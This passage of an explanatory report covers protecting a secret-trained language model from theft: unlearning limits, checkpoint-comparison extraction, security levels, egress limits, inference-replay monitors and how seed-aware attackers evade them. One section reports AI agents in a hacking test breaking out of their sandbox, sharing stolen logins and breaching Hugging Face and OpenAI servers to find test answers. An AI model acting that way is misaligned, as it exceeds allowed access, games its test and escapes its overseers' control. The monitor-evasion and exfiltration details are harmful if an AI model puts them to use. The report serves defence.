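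Whether 4-bit rounding restores forgotten facts depends on how the operator assembles the model. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) used gradient ascent on an adapter attached to a 4-bit base model. Accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 2.8% to 26.2% when they simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits, but it did not recover when they merged the adapter into the model and reduced the whole to 4 bits. Their own method kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at 4.4%, but accuracy on facts the model was supposed to keep was also about 4.5%, compared with 52% after gradient ascent. The agency should test the exact file it will deploy, because results from another version may not apply.

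Unlearning can also damage knowledge related to the removed text. Ataee and Triantafillou examined 12 methods and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change the inside of the model in very different ways. In one of their tests, a common method changed the model's sensitivity by 7% for the unwanted text, 6% for related text it should have kept, and 0.2% for unrelated text. An agency that tries to remove one report on a port might therefore weaken the model's knowledge of other reports on the same port.

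An unlearned model that recovers facts after fine-tuning may be learning them afresh. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore compares it with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, and gives both the same amount of fine-tuning. If the unlearned model recovers the facts faster, it probably still held some of the information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring the information back, which ideally wouldn't happen with a retrained model. But an agency that has a retrained model can use it instead of the unlearned one. Approximate unlearning is useful as a stopgap for people already approved for H, but it isn't good enough to justify taking H off the model's label.

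### The other copies

Replacing the model in service leaves many copies of what the old one learned. If the agency saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, five training passes would have produced 25 checkpoints totalling 3.5 terabytes. There may also be reduced-precision versions, adapters, and backups of all these files. The report may survive in the assembled corpus, its tokenised version and the test sets, and logged answers may contain parts of it.

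An old checkpoint is dangerous even after perfect retraining, because a thief can compare it with the new model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, favour words that became less likely after the removal. In simplified form, their score for each possible next word is

score = p_after × (p_before / p_after)^w

where w is greater than 1. Suppose the old model gives "Vienna" a probability of 20% and "Geneva" 30%, while the retrained model gives them 2% and 30%. The old model alone would choose Geneva. With w = 2, Vienna scores 0.02 × 10² = 2 and Geneva scores 0.3, so the comparison picks out the city in the deleted report.

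Wu and colleagues gave a small model the first half of each deleted passage from a set of test documents. The old version completed 10.1% of the passages exactly, the retrained version 0.4%, and the two used together 22.4%. With a larger model, using both versions raised the share from 38.4% to 43.8%. The agency should therefore destroy the old checkpoints, or keep a single copy offline under H's label if investigators need it. Destroying a checkpoint is much easier if the agency has encrypted each model version with its own key from the start, because deleting every copy of that key makes all of the version's encrypted backups unreadable.

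Models trained on the first model's outputs can also inherit passages it memorised. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student memorised 0.07% of the training passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. The student picked up only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but the ordinary small model had not. Students that learned from the teacher's written text inherited 2.7 times as many such passages as those that learned from its probabilities.

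These results are encouraging, but the students had trained on the same passages as the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show what outputs alone can pass on. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that a teacher's probabilities can pass memorised items to a student that was never trained on them. The agency can't tell which of the first model's answers drew on the H report, so it should add H to the label of every model trained on the first model's answers, and retrain those models on outputs from the corrected model.

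## Protecting the weights from theft

Cleaning the corpus and testing the model reduce what a thief could get, but they can't show that the weights hold no secrets. The agency therefore has to guard every copy as if it contained the whole archive. Much of the public advice written for AI companies also suits the agency, though the measures it recommends protect a large file far better than a short secret.

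### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level describes the strongest attacker a system can probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
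| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limits and logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their routine operations | Hardware limits on output, encryption during use, four layers |
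| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation, eight layers |

A company whose model holds pay policies might settle for SL3, which protects against disgruntled employees. The agency's most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, so it needs at least SL4, and SL5 if a rival state makes the archive a top priority. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with up to $1 billion.

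RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. Attackers can exploit a software flaw to run their own code, steal an employee's login, break the access control system, or bypass it by finding a less protected copy. They can also attack the AI software, eavesdrop on cables or on the signals that equipment gives off, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe or blackmail staff. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong protection against one group of attacks does little to stop the others, so an agency with excellent passwords can still lose its model if someone bribes a technician.

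Extra layers of security help most if they fail independently. If an attacker has a one-in-three chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 11% with two layers, 1.2% with four and 0.015% with eight. But if one administrator account can switch off all eight, the attacker needs only that account.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim that a system meets SL4 is therefore a rough expert judgement.

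### Progress by late 2026

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, started work on SL5 in March 2025. In *Security*, a conference talk that May, its co-lead Thiergart (2025) described about 40 people who wanted to give US AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders among the participants.

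By March 2026 the group had a technical team of 100 people and had written a first draft of a standard. It now aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and hardware, so SL5 is still a plan.

AI companies' public promises are more modest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. The report was published in February, so some companies may have promised more since.

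Governments also have work left to do. The more than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states as most important. Gekker and several of his co-authors work for companies that could profit from more spending on AI security, but RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for this bias. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

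The agency starts ahead of AI companies in some ways. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on US government standards for rooms where people handle compartmented secrets, and plan to base later versions on the Pentagon's rules for secret networks. The agency may already have guarded rooms, cleared staff and a network with no internet connection. However, Manning and Snowden also worked on closed government networks, and both could copy far more than their jobs required.

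### Fewer copies and fewer people

Keeping fewer copies is probably the cheapest protection. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, an agency that keeps 25 old checkpoints has a 40% chance of having at least one stolen. With two copies, the chance is 4%. RAND already expects an organisation at security level 2 (SL2) to keep the weights only on servers and to monitor every copy on its network.

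RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number is cut to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The experts were discussing AI companies, where many researchers work with the weights every day. The agency's analysts only ask the model questions, and most of its engineers only have to keep the service running. At SL3, even authorised people use the weights through software that makes copying difficult, so perhaps ten people at the agency would need more direct access.

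Two-person approval reduces the risk further. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would be willing to steal the model in a given year:

| People with access | Chance that one person could steal it alone | Chance that two willing people both have access |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

The two disloyal people would also have to find each other. These figures assume that people turn disloyal independently. That assumption fails if a foreign service recruits both, or if one of them approves requests without reading them. Two-person approval also helps against outsiders, because one stolen login is no longer enough.

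Software can enforce the rule, but an intruder may be able to change the software. Splitting the key that decrypts the weights is safer. The agency picks a random number A as long as the key K, and calculates B = K XOR A, where XOR writes a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match. If K is 1011 and A is 0110, then B is 1101. One custodian gets A and another gets B. Each number alone reveals nothing about K, but A XOR B gives K. Real keys have 256 binary digits, so nobody can guess the missing number. If either custodian loses their number, nobody can decrypt the weights, so the agency has to decide whether to keep a sealed copy of it. RAND's SL5 benchmark rules out any such way of recovering a key.

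Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on the weights, at least one of them from the highest of five vetting tiers. They doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to stop a determined state. The agency's existing clearances should reduce this problem.

### Encryption while the model runs

Encryption on disk doesn't protect weights in a running server's memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting them only inside a protected chip. It works roughly as follows:

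1. When the AI chip starts, a protected part of it calculates a short fingerprint of the chip's software and settings. Any change to these would change the fingerprint.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. A separate server, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.
4. If both are in order, the server sends the key in a form that only this chip can read.
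5. The chip decrypts the weights in its own memory, which the rest of the computer can't read.

Steps 1 to 3 are called attestation. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine would see only encrypted data, which removes the easiest route for an insider like Snowden. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing should be the next step in weight security, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. In 2026, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance. They put a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module built to guard weights, in eighth place.

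The chips on sale still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining several approved operations, none of which would release it alone. Chip makers need years to add security features, so large buyers have to ask for them early.

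A compartment manager who holds the key to their compartment's adapter could release that key only to a chip running software they had approved. But encryption during use does not change what the model writes. If the approved software lets an analyst ask for a source's name, the chip will decrypt the weights and the model will generate an answer.

### Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data

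Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in small isolated networks, called weight enclaves, inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is in a single building. The enclaves run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature, and nobody may write and run code directly inside them. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. At least two authorised people must be present in the protected rooms at all times.

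An enclave still has to send answers out. The draft therefore requires an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time, built into the hardware so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. The time a thief needs to get a file out over the network is

T = M / (c × r)

where M is the size of the file, c is how many times smaller the thief can make it, and r is the amount the thief can send out each day without being noticed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use an equivalent formula. They also assume that the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the theft each day, so the thief's chance of finishing is

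(1 − p)^T

If the thief can take 1 GB a day and the agency has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the results are:

| What the thief takes | Size sent | Time | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 140 GB | 140 days | 24% |
| Whole model, compressed 16 times | 8.75 GB | about 9 days | 92% |
| Text of all one million reports | 5 GB | 5 days | 95% |
| Small adapter | 200 MB | under 5 hours | 99.8% |
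| List of names | 20 KB | under 2 seconds | almost 100% |

The 16-fold figure comes from experiments by Brown and colleagues on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After compression and some further training, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2%, with about sevenfold compression, but that model had much less further training. Other measurements suggested that larger models are easier to compress.

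Brown and colleagues measured general ability, not whether a compressed model retains rare facts. Heavy compression may remove some of the agency's secrets, and a thief couldn't restore them by training on public text, as they could with general skills. But the agency shouldn't count on this loss, because the reports contain only about 0.6 GB of information and even the compressed file is large enough to hold all of it.

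A tighter limit on outgoing data makes the whole model much harder to steal. If the agency's staff get 100,000 answers a day of about 500 tokens each, only 200 MB of text needs to leave the server daily. A thief who could hide data equal to a tenth of that would get 20 MB out per day. Stealing the whole model would take 19 years, or more than 14 months if it were compressed, and the chance of finishing the compressed copy would be about 1%. The small adapter would still take only ten days, and the list of names less than a minute and a half.

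RAND's experts disagreed about egress limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they caused little inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. For the agency, they protect the full model well but do little to protect its secrets. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that otherwise an organisation needs other controls. Neither an adapter nor a list of names is large enough to meet that condition.

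The type of output also affects how quickly an attacker could steal the weights. Brown and colleagues estimated this for an attacker who controls 200,000 accounts on a public service with 100 million daily users. On their assumptions, stealing a model of 1.8 trillion parameters through text answers alone, without compression, would take about 16 years. If each user also received one image a day, the theft would take less than four months. The agency should therefore keep image, voice and video generation off the server that holds the secret weights.

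These calculations don't account for the risk of getting caught, which probably rises as a thief sends more data each day. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card. At SL4, RAND's benchmark bans personal devices near the servers, and at SL5 it also requires inspections and supervision of everyone who enters.

### Replaying answers to find leaks

An intruder who controls the model's server could hide stolen data in ordinary answers by changing some of the words. To catch this, the agency can have a second, trusted server check the first server's answers. The software that runs a model chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. If the trusted server uses the same weights, prompt and seed, it should choose almost exactly the same tokens. Checking an answer takes less time than writing it, because the server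 can process all the tokens at once.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested this on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they estimated that avoiding detection would slow an attacker by a factor of more than 200. A one-day theft would then take over six months, giving investigators time to find the intruder.

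Honest servers don't match perfectly either, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change a choice when two tokens are almost tied. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. An alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. The researchers instead gave more weight to mismatches that rounding couldn't easily explain, and added up the evidence over many answers.

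Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers do, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. On an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score tends not to grow. Four suspicious answers in a row would take it to about 915.

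The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching that level, however long the monitor runs. The researchers allowed another 0.5% for errors in estimating q, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit holds only while the model, its software and the kind of questions stay the same as during calibration.

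For each of four open models, the researchers used 250 honest answers to set up the monitor. They then tested it on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers. Some attackers didn't know the seed. Others did, and could make their changes look like rounding errors. The last two columns show results for attackers who knew the seed, at the middle and highest of three leak rates:

| Model | Seed unknown: typical number of answers before the alarm | Seed known: caught at middle rate | Seed known: caught at highest rate |
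|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed and raised no false alarms. An earlier detector from Rinberg and colleagues, set to trigger at the first "dangerous" token, missed all those attackers and raised false alarms on every honest stream. The new monitor did much worse against attackers who knew the seed, especially on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models use only part of their weights for each token, and their honest answers contained more mismatches, which made the attacks harder to detect. The agency should therefore keep the seed where an intruder on the answering server can't read it, if its software allows.

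Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that the leaks they missed might be too slow to steal the full weights but could still carry small secrets. The highest rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 0.03 hidden bits per token. Over 250 answers of average length, that comes to roughly 265 bytes, enough for about fifteen names. With 100,000 longer answers a day, the same rate would leak the 20 KB list in under three hours, but leaking the 140 GB model would take about 2,000 years, or more than a century with compression. The study didn't test whether an attacker could stay hidden for that long.

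A user can also steal a secret simply by asking the model for it, which replaying can't detect at all. If the model gives a source's name when asked, the trusted server will produce the same answer and find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues say their method doesn't cover a model that reveals information as part of its normal behaviour.

### Questions, logs and user accounts

A model can reveal short secrets in the same way it gives useful answers, so the agency has to control who queries it and what it can tell them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about technical know-how, which can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor sees. Their main defence is to divide the information so that fewer people and computers have all of it. For the agency, this means applying the all-documents rule to every model and adapter.

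Limiting how many questions each account can ask slows some attacks. At 100 questions a day, testing the names of 10,000 officials takes 100 days, and getting a passage that the model reproduces once in 1,000 attempts takes about ten days on average. But a spy with ten accounts would be ten times as fast, and someone who already knows which source to ask about may need only one question.

Logs can reveal such a campaign if somebody reviews them. The agency should look for long lists of similar questions, repeated requests for the same passage, and questions unrelated to a person's job. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, hardware protects the logs so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. The agency should also limit who can read the logs, because they contain the model's answers. An analyst with a good reason to ask about many sources will sometimes look like a spy, so someone who understands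 the analyst's work should review the alerts.

### Marking each copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that helps the owner identify a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues put 128 bits of information into one layer of a model, enough to record when and where that copy was made. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the mark's stored bits had changed, and error correction recovered the complete message. They didn't test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose.

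If the agency puts a different watermark in each server's copy of the weights, a stolen file would show which server it came from. That could narrow the suspects from everyone with access to a handful of people. But the agency first has to find the stolen file, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to publish it. If only the model's answers turn up, the watermark won't help, but a test fact planted in the training data might, because it could only have come from that data or the model.

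Brown and colleagues tried two other defences with less success. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also rearranged the weights at regular intervals so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but this failed because an attacker could put the weights back into a standard order.

### AI agents inside the network

Thieves are no longer only people or programs that people direct. In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal package server, in which they found a previously unknown flaw.

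The agents used this flaw to reach the internet from 8 July. They also used the package server as a message board to share tools and stolen login details. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

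Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of servers in its research network and obtained login tokens for the service that stores its secrets. They did this to solve their test tasks, not to steal weights. An alert that day prompted OpenAI to act, 11 days after some agents had first reached the internet. That would have been long enough to steal a compressed copy of the agency's model, which would take nine days at 1 GB a day.

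OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the package server. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The agents found another flaw the next day.

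Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defences to later drafts. The agency can start by giving each of its own AI agents a separate login and only the permissions its task needs. Agents should not be able to leave files for each other on shared servers or run code on the machines that hold the weights. Staff should stop an agent's work at the first sign of a break-in and investigate afterwards.

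An ordinary office assistant is less likely to behave like this. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. But an outside attacker can run agents without these restrictions, and OpenAI expects some to do so soon. Nevo also warns that AI will strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND's experts rated attackers' abilities in 2024, before AI could help them this much, so a system built to stop the criminals of that time may not stop criminals who use good AI agents. The agency should have its own testers attack the system with current models, and repeat the tests whenever much stronger models appear.

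### After a theft

An agency should write its response plan before an incident occurs. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked plans for AI security incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities, and the field still has to develop them. OpenAI's response in July shows what the first steps might be. Staff revoked stolen credentials, deleted accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected servers. They also moved the models involved into restricted storage, removed other copies and began changing the encryption keys.

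Even finding all the copies took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the work using this family of models by 23 July, then found another version still in use on 29 July. If an intruder has controlled the server, the logs may also be incomplete.

Next, the agency should assume that the thief has learned everything in the training data, and anything that the reports reveal in combination. It can question its own copy of the model to find out which secrets are easy to extract, and use the results to decide what to deal with first, but not to declare any secret safe. It needs to tell the managers of all ten compartments at once, along with any foreign partners whose reports were in the archive.

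The agency can replace some secrets within days or weeks, such as passwords, encryption keys, code names, radio frequencies and meeting places. It can't replace a person's identity or medical history, and moving a military base may take years. In these cases, it can only limit the harm, for example by changing how it uses the base.

If the model is stolen, the agency should first protect the people in danger. If the archive names 20,000 people and an officer needs ten minutes to judge the risk to each, the review would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two weeks for 40 officers. The agency should start with active sources in countries whose intelligence services are most likely to have stolen the model, especially sources who appear in many reports. It has to warn them carefully, because the sudden departure of ten officials from the same ministry may confirm the thief's suspicions. People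 who never worked for the agency may also be at risk if the stolen model's output wrongly suggests that they did.

Meanwhile, investigators can try to trace the copy by comparing outgoing traffic with the egress limits, checking who approved access to the weights, and searching public file-sharing networks, where LLaMA appeared within days. If they find a copy, its watermark may identify the server it came from. If they don't, they should keep the suspect server's disks and the record of each copy's watermark, since a stolen model may turn up years later.
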